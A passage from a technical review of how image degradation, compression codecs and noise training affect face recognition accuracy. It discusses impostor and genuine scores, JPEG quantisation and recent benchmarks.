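In practice, a genuine pair consists of two different photographs, which score less than 1 even when both are sharp. Suppose, as before, that a sharp genuine pair scores 0.60 and the threshold is 0.35. If one photograph is degraded, the score becomes $0.60\cos\varphi$ and falls below the threshold at about 54°. If photographs of two strangers are both degraded, their score reaches the threshold at only 36°. The 36° figure overstates the risk of false matches because it assumes that members of a cluster are identical, whereas real ones differ. If the similarity between members is 0.6, the strangers'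 score is $0.6\sin^2\varphi$, and false matches begin at about 50°. Raising the threshold to 0.50 would delay false matches until about 66°, but missed matches would then begin at 34°.

The model predicts average scores, but accuracy also depends on how widely the scores spread. At 60°, the gap between genuine and impostor averages is 0.50 when one image is degraded and 0.25 when both are. The smaller gap alone would make pairs of degraded images harder to judge. But ArcFace did better on pairs of small faces than on mixed pairs in the low-resolution study described earlier, so either the spread of the scores must have mattered or the small faces had moved in ways the model leaves out.

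### The two errors in real comparisons

*Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (Cuellar, To and Mehrotra, 2025) tested an ArcFace encoder on synthetic faces, comparing degraded probes with a sharp gallery at a fixed threshold. Missed matches increased with blur and loss of resolution, while false matches were most common when the probes were near their original quality.

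The toy model explains the drop in false matches if it includes lookalikes. Two strangers who score 0.40 when both pictures are sharp score $0.40\cos60°=0.20$ when the embedding of one picture has turned by 60°. But the model doesn't predict the many false matches that low contrast and excessive brightness could produce in the same experiment. These changes may move the embedding in a direction that some sharp faces share.

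Signs that image quality affects impostor scores appeared before deep encoders became standard. *Can Facial Uniqueness be Inferred from Impostor Scores?* (Dutta, Veldhuis and Spreeuwers, 2013) compared an artificial average face with photographs of 250 people while varying the photographs' pose, motion blur or noise. Every comparison was an impostor pair, since the average face belonged to none of these people. The scores shifted in all four systems tested, but not in the same way. In FaceVACS, a commercial system, the average impostor score fell as quality got worse.

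Dutta and colleagues also examined a measure of how distinctive a face is, calculated from its impostor scores. For FaceVACS, the correlation between this measure in two sessions fell from 0.68 with unaltered photographs to 0.13 when the photographs from one session had 31 pixels of motion blur. A face could therefore appear common or distinctive because of the camera.

Deep networks made the opposite error, giving high similarity scores to some impostor pairs (images of two different people). *An Experimental Evaluation of Covariates Effects on Unconstrained Face Verification* (2018) examined such pairs where the face detector had low confidence. Most consisted of two very blurred faces with similar backgrounds. The backgrounds may also have raised the scores, so these examples do not isolate the effect of blur.

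Dai and colleagues give a clearer example. They used a public 100-layer ArcFace encoder to search for the people in IJB-C among pictures of about two million people in a training collection. They set the threshold so that only 0.1% of searches for an absent person should exceed it. With 3,567 people and at most eight pictures each, that allows fewer than 30 false alarms.

The search flagged 510 people, and 34.5% of these matches, about 176, were to pictures with no discernible face. Such pictures, which included blank crops, plain colour fields and severe blur, made up 3.3% of the comparison base. Thirty pictures accounted for 184 matches. Dai and colleagues call the faceless pictures similarity hubs, meaning they score highly against many people. The toy model suggests that the matching IJB-C pictures were mostly of poor quality too, though the paper doesn't report this.

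In a police search, one blurred gallery picture can put a stranger at the top of the candidate list. When blur has moved the probe's embedding 60° from that of a sharp copy, the probe scores 0.50 against the sharp copy of the right face and 0.75 against an equally blurred stranger.

### Very small faces

Chai, Ng and colleagues (2023), in *Recognizability Embedding Enhancement for Very Low-Resolution Face Recognition and Quality Estimation*, measured how far faces in TinyFace, a set of natural low-resolution photographs, lie from the centre of the cluster of unrecognisable faces. The distribution of distances had two peaks. Many faces lay far from the cluster, but a large group lay very close to it, and people also found these faces hard to recognise.

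A photograph whose embedding lies near the cluster may still contain information about identity that the encoder can't use. Chai and colleagues assume that many of these faces still contain useful patterns, and train encoders to move their embeddings away from the cluster.

In a verification test that Deng, Xiong and colleagues built from TinyFace, where both images in a pair may be poor, their system wrongly rejected 68.2% of genuine pairs at an FMR of one in 100, and 97.9% at one in 1,000. The threshold probably had to be high because poor photographs of different people received high similarity scores. The evidence for this is that treating faces near the cluster as uncertain, and so as non-matches, considerably reduced wrong rejections at the same FMRs.

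### Do encoders from 2025 and 2026 still show the effect?

Newer encoders tolerate more damage, but the published results don't show whether the cluster has disappeared. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) found that degraded probes reduced performance less for AdaFace and TransFace than for ArcFace and FaceNet. The task was to decide whether a person was in the gallery, so it measured the effects of degradation, not the positions of the embeddings. The search by Dai and colleagues shows that hubs still affect an encoder in current use, but that encoder wasn't specially trained on poor images.

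Dilaver and Riggan (2026) report in *Low-Quality Face Recognition using Center Aligned Representations and Local Margin Constraints* that recent methods' accuracy at identifying people is around 25% to 50% lower on TinyFace and the surveillance set SurvFace than on standard tests. Fine-tuning an encoder on poor images often improves recognition of those images but harms recognition of sharp ones. These losses could come from a persistent cluster of embeddings, but also from photographs that contain too little information to identify anyone.

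*Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* (2026) found that the severity of damage mattered far more than whether it was blur or low resolution. This would happen if both kinds of damage moved embeddings to the same region, but the design would also explain it, because the blur and resolution settings were already known to be about equally harmful.

No encoder can avoid this effect entirely. If a picture contains no information about identity, its embedding cannot depend on who was photographed, so on average it can be no more similar to the right person's sharp photograph than to a stranger's. Training on poor images can only raise the level of degradation at which this happens. An encoder could in principle scatter uninformative pictures in many directions, so such pictures of different people need not have similar embeddings.

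Repeating Shi and Jain's experiment with encoders trained on poor images would show how much the two similarity curves have changed, and how much blur or noise an encoder now tolerates before it gives different people similar embeddings. Comparing the average embeddings of heavily blurred, noisy and compressed faces would also show whether they all end up in the same region of the embedding space.

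## How much compression can a face image take?

A modern codec (a method of compressing and decompressing images) can shrink a 112-pixel colour face crop about 37-fold, to one kilobyte, with little loss of recognition accuracy. Below about 800 bytes, recognition errors rise steeply for most codecs. JPEG, the oldest of them, barely reduces accuracy at 1,024 bytes but is almost useless at 512.

### How JPEG discards detail

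JPEG first separates brightness from colour. Quinn and Grother (2011), in *Performance of Face Recognition Algorithms on Compressed Images*, explain that most encoders then keep only one colour value for each 2-by-2 group of pixels, because the eye is less sensitive to colour than to brightness. The encoder then computes the 64 cosine coefficients of each 8-by-8-pixel block. For the pattern with index $u$ across and $v$ down, the coefficient is

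$$C(u,v)=\frac{a_ua_v}{4}\sum_{x=0}^{7}\sum_{y=0}^{7}f(x,y)\cos\frac{(2x+1)u\pi}{16}\cos\frac{(2y+1)v\pi}{16}$$

Here $f$ is the pixel value (0 to 255) minus 128. The constant $a_0$ is $1/\sqrt2$, and all the others are 1. $C(0,0)$ gives the block's average brightness, and the other 63 coefficients describe the variation within it. Across a 112-pixel-wide crop, a pattern that varies only from left to right has $7u$ cycles, or between 7 and 49.

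A decoder could still recover the brightness values almost exactly at this point. The main loss comes from quantisation, in which the encoder divides each coefficient by a step size $q$ and rounds the result to a whole number $k$:

$$k=\text{round}\left(\frac{C}{q}\right),\qquad \hat C=kq$$

The decoder gets back $\hat C$ instead of $C$. A coefficient smaller than half a step becomes zero, and its pattern vanishes from the block. The encoder packs the whole numbers without further loss, and long runs of zeros take up very little space.

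The JPEG standard includes an example set of step sizes, and the widely used libjpeg software enlarges them as the quality setting falls. The table lists the steps for left-to-right brightness patterns at qualities 25 and 7, the mildest and harshest settings in the benchmark by Kang and colleagues. It also gives the amplitude, in grey levels, below which a pattern disappears.

| Cycles per crop width | Step at quality 25 | Disappears below | Step at quality 7 | Disappears below |
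|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 22 | 2 | 79 | 7 |
| 14 | 20 | 2 | 71 | 6 |
| 28 | 48 | 4 | 171 | 15 |
| 49 | 122 | 11 | 255 | 23 |

Moderate JPEG compression moves the embedding very little. Fine detail goes first because JPEG rounds it in larger steps and because fine patterns are usually weaker. At quality 25, most patterns up to 28 cycles survive, and these influence match scores most. Unlike noise, JPEG also adds few false patterns to smooth skin until the edges between blocks become visible.

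Grm and colleagues found that their four networks kept nearly all their accuracy until the lowest quality setting. They say that only the average of each block survives at that setting, so the image becomes a grid of flat squares with as much detail as a copy one eighth as wide. Accuracy at that setting was about the same as under Gaussian blur with $\sigma=5$ pixels.

The match is plausible. Most of their networks took images 224 pixels wide, on which 8-pixel squares can show patterns of up to 14 cycles across the image. The blur keeps 53% of the contrast at 8 cycles and 15% at 14. On a 112-pixel crop, the same squares could show only 7 cycles, so the lowest setting would do far more harm. The mosaic also simplifies what libjpeg produces, because libjpeg normally caps the step size at 255, and an edge of more than about 35 grey levels through the middle of a block still leaves a trace.

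### From 24 kilobytes to one

Quinn and Grother, at NIST, tested six commercial algorithms from 2010. They compressed one photograph of each pair and left the other uncompressed, as happens when a passport chip stores a compressed reference picture. With 96 pixels between the eyes, some algorithms began to lose accuracy when the image was compressed to 16,000 bytes, while others tolerated 8,000. Quinn and Grother recommended at least 24,000 bytes.

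They also found that shrinking a picture before JPEG compression often reduced errors, because fewer pixels then shared the same number of bytes. For a file of $x$ bytes, the best distance between the eyes was roughly

$$y=\min(0.464\,x^{0.546},\,96)\ \text{pixels}$$

This gives 78 pixels for 12,000 bytes and 29 for 2,000, the smallest size they tested.

Later work has aimed at much smaller files, because a printed barcode has room for only about a kilobyte of image beside the digital signature and other data. ISO is developing a standard for such images, *Compact biometric samples for 2D barcodes*. Grother, Ngan and Hom (2025), in *Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE)*, tested images this small using 465,352 police mugshots. They reduced the faces to widths of 64 to 160 pixels and file sizes of 600 to 1,200 bytes. Four commercial algorithms then compared them with ordinary mugshots,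 making 1.25 million comparisons between images of the same person and 93 million between images of different people.

At 960 bytes, the false non-match rate (FNMR) was close to that for the original photographs. It was slightly higher at 800 bytes and clearly higher at 600, regardless of codec. WebP generally did best, followed by AVIF, HEIC and JPEG 2000. JPEG could not produce a 600-byte file at any width, and at 160 pixels it failed to bring at least 96% of the faces down even to 1,200 bytes. Hair, beards and patterned clothing make a picture harder to compress because their fine, high-contrast detail takes up bytes that could otherwise encode the face.

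The smallest width, 64 pixels, changed genuine scores least at every file size. Grother and colleagues therefore suggest this width, which leaves 19 to 27 pixels between the eyes. The 2011 formula gives 20 pixels for a 1,024-byte file, although Quinn and Grother had fitted it to larger files and older algorithms.

Compression did not raise the FMR at a fixed threshold in either NIST study. This fits the pattern described for the unrecognisable cluster, where comparing a poor image with a sharp one mainly causes missed matches. The results don't show that comparing two heavily compressed images is equally safe. Genuine scores also fell at sizes where the FNMR hardly changed, so a compressed reference leaves less margin for a badly lit or blurred live picture.

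### The Innovatrics benchmark

Hurtik and Sochor (2026), in *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression*, compared ten existing codecs and two versions of their own at limits of 1,024 and 512 bytes. The existing codecs included JPEG, JPEG 2000, WebP, AVIF, HEIF and JPEG XL, as well as JPEG-AI, a new standard that uses a neural network. The benchmark covered two collections:

- Color FERET, with 11,335 studio crops of 994 people, many of them turned away from the camera
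- AI-Solutions-KK, with 17,534 crops of 105 people in everyday photographs

The main results come from ArcFace, LVFace-L, TopoFR-R100 and the very small EdgeFace-XS. The ranking of the codecs largely did not depend on the encoder when checked with ten more. In the main tests, Hurtik and Sochor compared compressed images with uncompressed ones, using every genuine pair and up to 5 million impostor pairs. The table gives EERs in per cent for ArcFace on 112-pixel Color FERET crops. Without compression, the EER was 0.04%.

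| Codec | 1,024 bytes | 960 bytes | 768 bytes | 512 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 0.25 | 0.28 | 1.06 | 33.35 |
| JPEG 2000 | 3.23 | 3.23 | 7.78 | 19.50 |
| HEIF | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.63 | 12.12 |
| AVIF | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 2.71 |
| JPEG XL | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.55 | 2.02 |
| WebP | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.46 |
| JPEG-AI | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| Innovatrics codec, larger version | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.22 |

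The EER understates the damage at a stricter threshold. AVIF and JPEG XL had EERs of only 2% to 3% at 512 bytes, but with either codec the encoders rejected at least 28% of genuine pairs at an FMR of one in 10,000. They rejected 6.0% with WebP, 2.9% with JPEG-AI and 1.8% with the larger Innovatrics codec. On the everyday photographs, they rejected 24.3% with WebP and 6.9% with the Innovatrics codec.

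Hurtik and Sochor work for Innovatrics, which sells face recognition, and their own codec ranks first at 512 bytes. The company also has a commercial interest in the barcode market. It co-sponsored a workshop where the UN refugee agency discussed using the draft standard, according to Biometric Update's *UNHCR looks to face biometrics as QR code standard advances*.

Some of Hurtik and Sochor's results count against simple bias toward their own codec. They rate it as tied with JPEG-AI at 1,024 bytes and report that one of its special features, a separate stream of identity data, gave no measurable benefit with independent encoders. Its lead over WebP at 512 bytes also held when they tested it with an encoder that they had kept out of its development. But they ran WebP at maximum effort and left AVIF and JPEG XL at default settings, so small differences between those codecs mean little. The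 NIST results support the general finding that about one kilobyte is enough, but NIST did not test neural codecs, so the 512-byte result still needs outside replication.

### Why JPEG fails so suddenly

When JPEG face images shrink from 768 to 512 bytes, ArcFace's equal error rate (EER) rises from 1% to 33%. The other three main encoders have EERs between 18% and 29% at 512 bytes, so the failure isn't specific to ArcFace.

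The file format probably explains much of it. A colour JPEG needs roughly 300 bytes for headers, step sizes and code tables, which leaves about 720 bytes for the picture in a 1,024-byte file and about 210 in a 512-byte file. A 112-pixel crop has 196 brightness blocks and 98 colour blocks, so the space per block drops from about 20 bits to 6. Each block needs a few bits for its average and an end marker, so almost nothing remains in the smaller file for patterns inside the block. Flat blocks can carry no detail finer than 7 cycles per crop width.

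Fixed overhead may also explain why HEIF and AVIF lose more than WebP. Their containers can take up a few hundred bytes, whereas a simple WebP header takes about 30.

As expected, shrinking the face first helps JPEG. At 512 bytes, the EER is 4.6% for 64-pixel crops and 33.4% for 112-pixel crops. The EER for 224-pixel crops is 10.0%, but this is not a fair comparison because JPEG often could not reach 512 bytes at that width, and Hurtik and Sochor then scored the smallest file it could produce.

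Compression and noise can have very different effects at the same pixel error. Hurtik and Sochor measure pixel fidelity as peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which for a root-mean-square error $\varepsilon$ on a 0–1 scale is

$$\text{PSNR}=-20\log_{10}\varepsilon$$

JPEG's median PSNR on these crops is 29.3 decibels at 1,024 bytes and 22.0 at 512, equivalent to root-mean-square errors of 0.034 and 0.079 on a 0-to-1 pixel scale. The error at 512 bytes is about equal to the mildest Gaussian noise in Kang and colleagues' benchmark, under which the best encoders still judged more than 99% of pairs correctly. Yet the median cosine similarity between a 512-byte JPEG and its original is only 0.07, close to the score for photographs of two different people. The two studies used different encoders and photographs, but the gap is large enough to suggest that losing the face's structure harms recognition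 far more than random noise of the same size.

### Resolution and pixel fidelity

Hurtik and Sochor report that shrinking crops to 112 pixels removes almost no identity information. The embeddings before and after shrinking had a cosine similarity above 0.99 for most encoders, although it was 0.90 for LVFace-L. The main encoders take 112-pixel images anyway, so they would never have received the extra detail. A 112-pixel crop has a quarter as many pixels to store as a 224-pixel one.

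Their claim that pixel fidelity is a poor guide to identity at 1,024 bytes rests partly on two older neural codecs, whose error rates were unreliable because they had been scored on a subset of 300 crops. The correlation between PSNR and EER was −0.45 across all twelve codecs but −0.82 without those two, so PSNR did track identity fairly well. LPIPS, a neural-network measure of visual similarity, remained a poor guide. At 512 bytes, all the fidelity measures tracked the EER.

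A codec with lower PSNR can still produce higher match scores. At 1,024 bytes, the larger Innovatrics codec has a lower PSNR than JPEG (28.6 against 29.3 decibels), but its images have a similarity of 0.948 to their originals, compared with 0.851 for JPEG. These similarities come from another Innovatrics encoder and only 64 crops per codec. Even so, a buyer choosing a codec should test match scores directly.

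### Can compression improve recognition?

*Optimizing Image Preparation and Compression for Face Recognition within 1024 Bytes* reports that compression appeared to improve recognition. On frontal Color FERET photographs, an AdaFace encoder rejected 32 of 6,968 genuine pairs without compression, 22 with greyscale JPEG, and only 5 when one image was a 1,024-byte JPEG-AI file. The researchers suggest that this was because compression removed noise.

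A more direct explanation is the threshold, which they reset for each codec to give an FMR of one in a million. This lowered it from 0.586 for uncompressed images to 0.517 for JPEG-AI. Compression had reduced the scores of the most similar impostor pairs, so a lower threshold gave the same FMR. Average genuine scores fell too, so a system that kept its original threshold would probably not have shown the improvement. Each threshold is also based on only eight false matches, and the JPEG-AI images were greyscale, which may explain part of the difference. When the comparison included side views, rejections rose from 4 of about 40,000 without compression to 6 with the best codecs and 34 with JPEG.

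### Repeated compression

Compressing a JPEG again with the same blocks and step sizes changes it very little, because every coefficient is already a whole number of steps. If someone crops the picture first, the new blocks straddle the old ones, so the encoder rounds different coefficients. It may also use bytes to preserve the old block edges as if they were part of the face.

Most photographs have already been compressed once. The NIST mugshots were JPEGs with a median size of about 34,000 bytes, so the good results at 960 bytes came from images that had been compressed twice. Hurtik and Sochor tested harsher sequences, comparing pairs in which both images had been compressed. Most combinations of modern codecs added less than about one percentage point to the EER, but converting from JPEG XL to HEIF added 16 to 21 points, and converting from JPEG XL to AVIF added 7 to 13. They advise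 against any sequence that includes JPEG 2000. Leftover artefacts alone don't explain why these conversions fail when others are nearly harmless, so the result may depend on the particular software.

### Video

None of these studies measured face recognition on compressed video. The closest evidence is the results for WebP, AVIF and HEIF, image formats derived from video codecs. They compress a photograph much as those codecs compress a key frame, which the decoder can display without using any other frame.

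Most video frames fall between key frames, and the encoder predicts each block in them by copying a patch from another frame and shifting it to follow the movement. It then stores a coarsely rounded correction. When the prediction is poor, as with a turning head or changing light, the face may keep blurred or misplaced detail from earlier frames. Motion blur removes fine detail before compression begins, and sensor noise takes up bytes because the encoder can't predict it.

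A surveillance stream of 2 megabits per second at 25 frames per second averages 10,000 bytes per frame. In a 1920-by-1080 picture, a face 60 pixels wide and high covers 0.17% of the area, so its proportional share is 17 bytes. A moving face receives more than that, because a still background needs almost no data, and the encoder can also reuse detail of the face from earlier frames. The 800-byte limit for single images therefore can't be applied to video. Measuring the limit for video would require uncompressed recordings of known people, encoded at several bit rates, with separate match scores for key frames and predicted frames.

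## Do findings about image classifiers carry over to face recognition?

Findings about object classifiers carry over only partly to face recognition, and some have not been tested directly on faces. In both fields, networks that are more accurate on clean images also tend to withstand corruption better. Updating a network's normalisation statistics helps classifiers considerably, but it helped a face encoder mainly against noise and low contrast and hardly at all against other corruption. A face network trained on gradually sharper images remained tolerant of blur, while an object network trained the same way lost its tolerance almost at once.

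### ImageNet-C and its successors

Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich score a classifier on ImageNet-C relative to AlexNet, a network from 2012. If $E_{s,c}$ is the error rate for corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the corruption error is

$$\text{CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

ResNet-50, the best network in Hendrycks and Dietterich's main comparison, had an error rate that averaged 76.7% of AlexNet's across the 15 corruption types. Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train on these corruptions, so that scores would reflect how well networks perform on unfamiliar damage.

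Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that ImageNet-C no longer tests how models trained on web pictures handle unfamiliar damage. They searched LAION, a huge collection of web pictures, and easily found noisy, blurred and compressed ones like those in ImageNet-C. A high score may therefore come from training on the same kinds of damage. For a fairer test, they designed six distortions that are rare on the web, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of smaller pictures or covering it with stickers. One large vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a set of patches) assigned 99.8% of clean pictures to the correct category out of 16, but only 45.2% of the mosaics and 24.6% of the pictures with stickers. People found the distortions hard too. In a laboratory test with 19 participants, the best model roughly matched the best person on three distortions and did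 clearly better on the other three.

The same doubt applies to face benchmarks, because face encoders are also trained on web photographs. Those photographs probably include plenty of blur and JPEG compression, but much less of the heavy pixel noise found at the highest severities.

Researchers still use ImageNet-C. *DINOv3* (2025) presents a general-purpose image model trained without labels and reports that it was the most robust on ImageNet-C among the models compared. Many networks still handle noise poorly. In *SwordBench* (2026), which examined two object categories, Gaussian and shot noise were the only corruptions that lowered accuracy consistently across networks. *Later Is Better* (2026) tested small vision transformers on two harder successors to ImageNet-C. At severity 5, the networks averaged 47% to 51% on ImageNet-$\overline{\text{C}}$ and 41% to 43% on ImageNet-3DCC. The researchers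 had slimmed these networks down for speed, so larger ones should do better.

### How face recognition differs from classification

A classifier assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of categories, all of which appear in its training data. If developers also train it on corrupted pictures, it can learn to classify a blurred dog correctly. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned their vision transformer on the six distortions, its accuracy on pictures with stickers rose from 24.6% to 67.4%. A face encoder, however, has to represent blurred photographs of people who were absent from its training data, so a network that recognises blurred pictures of people it was trained on may still be a poor encoder.

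A classifier is right whenever the correct category has the highest score, even if corruption has lowered every score. A face system with a fixed threshold can miss a genuine pair if blur lowers the pair's similarity below that threshold. A remedy that only keeps the scores in the right order can therefore correct a classifier's errors but leave a face system with many missed matches. A search that returns the best candidates without a threshold is closer to classification, because it also depends only on the order of the scores.

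In image classification, objects appear at many sizes and against varied backgrounds. A blur that ruins a small object may hardly affect a large one, and the water around a boat can help identify it. Li and colleagues suspect that their best models used such background clues. In face recognition, alignment makes all faces about the same size and removes most of the background, so a given blur deletes the same range of detail from each face. That may make blur easier to learn, but with less background the model has fewer other clues.

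A rough outline is enough to tell a dog from a car, but all faces have much the same outline. Recognising a person therefore depends on small differences that corruption can easily hide. This is one proposed reason why encoders group badly degraded faces together in a cluster of unrecognisable images. The difference between face recognition and image classification is one of degree, since ImageNet classifiers must also distinguish more than a hundred breeds of dog.

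### Training with noise

The main evidence on noise training comes from *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, by Dong Yin and colleagues (2019). They trained some classifiers on ordinary pictures and others on pictures with added Gaussian noise. The noise varied in strength, up to $\sigma=0.1$ for CIFAR-10 (32-by-32-pixel images in ten categories) and up to $\sigma=0.4$ for ImageNet. The table shows percentage accuracy without and with noise training, averaged over five severities of each corruption.

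| Test images | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3 → 93.7 | 76.2 → 74.3 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 → 92.3 | 42.9 → 68.2 |
| Frosted-glass blur | 56.8 → 80.5 | 41.9 → 52.2 |
| Defocus blur | 84.6 → 83.7 | 50.2 → 52.9 |
| Zoom blur | 80.5 → 81.6 | 36.6 → 36.5 |
| Motion blur | 80.8 → 77.2 | – |
| JPEG compression | 80.1 → 90.8 | 66.3 → 70.0 |
| Fog | 90.0 → 71.9 | 57.2 → 47.4 |
| Low contrast | 82.3 → 57.0 | 44.5 → 35.8 |

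Noise training greatly improves accuracy under noise but lowers it by 9 to 25 points under fog and low contrast. It also helps a good deal against frosted-glass blur, but it changes the results for defocus and zoom blur by less than three points and worsens them for motion blur, so the common claim that it helps against blur is only partly right.

To explain the trade-off, Yin and colleagues mapped how sensitive each network was to patterns of different spatial frequency. They added one striped pattern at a time to an image $X$:

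$$\tilde X_{ij}=X+r\,v\,U_{ij}$$

Here $U_{ij}$ is the pattern with frequency coordinates $i$ and $j$, scaled so that its squared pixel values sum to one. The number $v$ sets its strength, and $r$ is randomly +1 or −1. They added the pattern to each colour channel separately, ran the classifier on many altered images and recorded its error rate. Repeating this for every pattern gives a square map of error rates, with the coarsest patterns at the centre and the finest at the edges. For ImageNet they used $v=15.7$, which on an image 224 pixels wide is a root-mean-square change of $15.7/224=0.07$ per pixel.

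The maps showed that noise training made networks much less sensitive to fine patterns but slightly more sensitive to the coarsest ones. Fog and low contrast mainly alter coarse patterns, so they affect a network more if it has come to rely on those patterns.

One experiment by Yin and colleagues doesn't fit this explanation. They trained a network with random noise that had the same frequency spectrum as fog. The network became less sensitive to coarse patterns, as expected, but its accuracy under the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suspect that a network can easily learn to ignore fine patterns, which carry little of a picture's power, but not coarse ones.

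The large face benchmarks compare encoders with different structures and losses, but none compares the same encoder trained with and without noise, so they can't show whether face recognition has the same trade-off. The trade-off would be harmful there, because the strongest loss of contrast in Kang and colleagues' benchmark already reduces the weakest encoder to guessing. A sensitivity map would be an easy first check. For an encoder $e$, the average of $1-\cos(e(X),e(\tilde X_{ij}))$ could replace the error rate, and on a 112-pixel crop $v=7.8$ would change the pixels as much as in the ImageNet test.

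### From one corruption to another

Classifiers trained on one corruption often fail on another. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite experiments in which fine-tuning on one type of blur did not make a network robust to other types, and fine-tuning on several types could slightly reduce its accuracy. Methods that seem general can have the same weakness. According to Li and colleagues, Mintun and colleagues found in 2021 that some ways of varying the training images improved robustness on ImageNet-C only because they resembled its corruptions.

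Training on many corruptions at once transfers better. Yin and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers on all the available corruptions except one, then tested them on the one left out. Accuracy was higher than with ordinary training for 12 of the 13 corruptions. It rose from 72.7% to 94.5% under Gaussian blur, but only from 90.0% to 90.6% under fog. Part of the improvement comes from similar corruptions that remained in the training set, such as defocus when Gaussian blur was left out. AutoAugment, a learned mixture of image transformations, also raised accuracy on all but one corruption, even after Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast changes.

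Face encoders fail in a related way when they compare a degraded photograph with a sharp one. *Low-Resolution Face Recognition via Adaptable Instance-Relation Distillation* compares encoders trained on sharp faces with others trained only on small ones. The table gives accuracy in per cent on LFW for faces of 16 by 16 pixels.

| Loss | Training faces | Both photographs small | One small, one sharp |
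|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | sharp | 84.1 | 80.7 |
| ArcFace | small | 92.3 | 66–67 |
| MagFace | sharp | 88.7 | 82.7 |
| MagFace | small | 95.0 | 72.8 |

Training on small faces raised scores when both photographs were small but clearly lowered them when only one was. The paper gives two values for one ArcFace result. The encoders trained on small faces were also smaller networks, but size alone is unlikely to have raised one score and lowered the other. More likely, they never learned to give similar encodings to a small and a sharp picture of the same person. The drop disappeared at 64 by 64 pixels, where the two kinds of picture differ less.

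A classifier can't fail in quite this way because it never compares two pictures. The experiment does not show whether an encoder trained on noise would be more or less robust to blur.

### Updating the normalisation statistics

Schneider and colleagues found that recalculating the means and variances in a classifier's batch normalisation layers on corrupted images recovers some of its lost accuracy. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) found a significant improvement using only a few corrupted images. Other methods adjust a classifier further while it is in use, but they seem to depend on this recalculation. In *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023), these methods did roughly 15% to 50% worse when they kept the old statistics.

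The new statistics fluctuate strongly when they are estimated from small batches, as *DELTA* (2023) shows. *Unraveling Batch Normalization for Realistic Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) traces much of the error to batches that contain too few categories. For the estimates to be reliable, the corruption also has to stay the same over many consecutive images, according to *Dynamic Batch Norm Statistics Update for Natural Robustness* (2023).

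These conditions can be hard to meet in face recognition. A border gate photographs one traveller at a time, and a surveillance camera may supply fifty frames of the same person. The new mean from those frames would include the person's own features, so subtracting it could remove some of what identifies them.

Seo and colleagues nevertheless report gains of up to 41.5% for faces. This is a relative increase. Under the strongest loss of contrast, accuracy rose from 55.35% to 78.32%, which is 23 percentage points:

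$$\frac{78.32-55.35}{55.35}\approx 41.5\%$$

The main test used one encoder, the 100-layer TopoFR, and 6,000 pairs made from 700 photographs of 70 Korean celebrities. Each run applied one corruption at one severity, and the encoder adapted to batches of 16, 32 or 48 photographs.

The method changes more than the statistics. It is a version of Tent, a technique for classifiers that also adjusts the scale and shift applied by each normalisation layer, in order to make the category probabilities more decisive. An encoder has no category probabilities, so Seo and colleagues treat the $D$ numbers $z_k$ in an embedding as if they were category scores, and reduce the entropy

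$$H=-\sum_{k=1}^{D}p_k\log p_k,\qquad p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{l=1}^{D}e^{z_l}}$$

The individual numbers in an embedding don't stand for categories. Rotating all embeddings together would change $H$ but leave every cosine similarity unchanged, so a lower $H$ does not necessarily mean better recognition. In the main test, three adjustment steps gave lower accuracy than one in every condition. The benefit therefore probably comes from the new statistics, although Seo and colleagues did not test these alone.

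The table shows accuracy before and after adaptation, in per cent, with one step and batches of 48.

| Corruption | Severity 3 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Low contrast | 92.0 → 97.8 | 55.4 → 78.3 |
| Speckle noise | 85.2 → 91.3 | 62.6 → 79.6 |
| Gaussian noise | 88.4 → 92.2 | 60.7 → 73.8 |
| Frost | 87.0 → 87.6 | 82.8 → 83.9 |
| Facial distortion | 82.2 → 81.6 | 70.2 → 71.2 |
| Saturation | 99.0 → 98.9 | 96.2 → 96.1 |
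| Pixelation | 97.5 → 97.6 | 89.8 → 89.3 |
| Defocus blur | 78.6 → 72.6 | 65.6 → 63.9 |
| Zoom blur | 96.6 → 96.6 | 92.4 → 90.4 |
| Spatter | 96.0 → 95.4 | 84.1 → 81.9 |

At severity 5, the average score over all ten corruptions rose by 4.9 points, entirely because of gains on low contrast and the two kinds of noise. Scores on the other seven fell by 0.6 points on average. Seo and colleagues count zoom blur among the significant gains, but their figures show a loss of two points. Differences this small mean little, because the unadapted encoder scored 60.7% under the strongest Gaussian noise in this test and 64.7% in another with the same set-up.

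They also tried a 50-layer TopoFR on AgeDB-30. Under the strongest Gaussian noise, adaptation raised its accuracy from 60.6% to 70.3% with batches of 48 and to 72.7% with batches of 256. Accuracy under equally severe defocus blur also rose slightly, so adaptation doesn't always reduce accuracy on blurred images. But at the mildest severity, adaptation with batches of 48 lowered accuracy for all ten corruption types.

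Adaptation also shifts the match scores themselves. For the Korean photographs under the strongest Gaussian noise, the average cosine similarities were:

| | Genuine pairs | Impostor pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Before adaptation | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| After adaptation | 0.21 | 0.10 |

The gap between the scores of genuine and impostor pairs doubled, and the scores became less spread out, which explains the higher accuracy. But assuming normally distributed scores, a system with a fixed threshold of 0.35 would have accepted roughly nine in ten impostor pairs before adaptation and rejected roughly nine in ten genuine pairs after it. The accuracy figures don't reflect this because the LFW procedure refits the threshold. An operator would have to reset the threshold whenever the encoder adapted.

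Another difficulty is that an adapted encoder may no longer place a new photograph near a stored embedding of the same person that the original encoder computed months earlier. Classifiers don't have this problem, because a label such as "dog" means the same before and after adaptation. Seo and colleagues appear to have passed both photographs of every pair through the adapted encoder, which avoids the problem.

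### Clean accuracy and robustness

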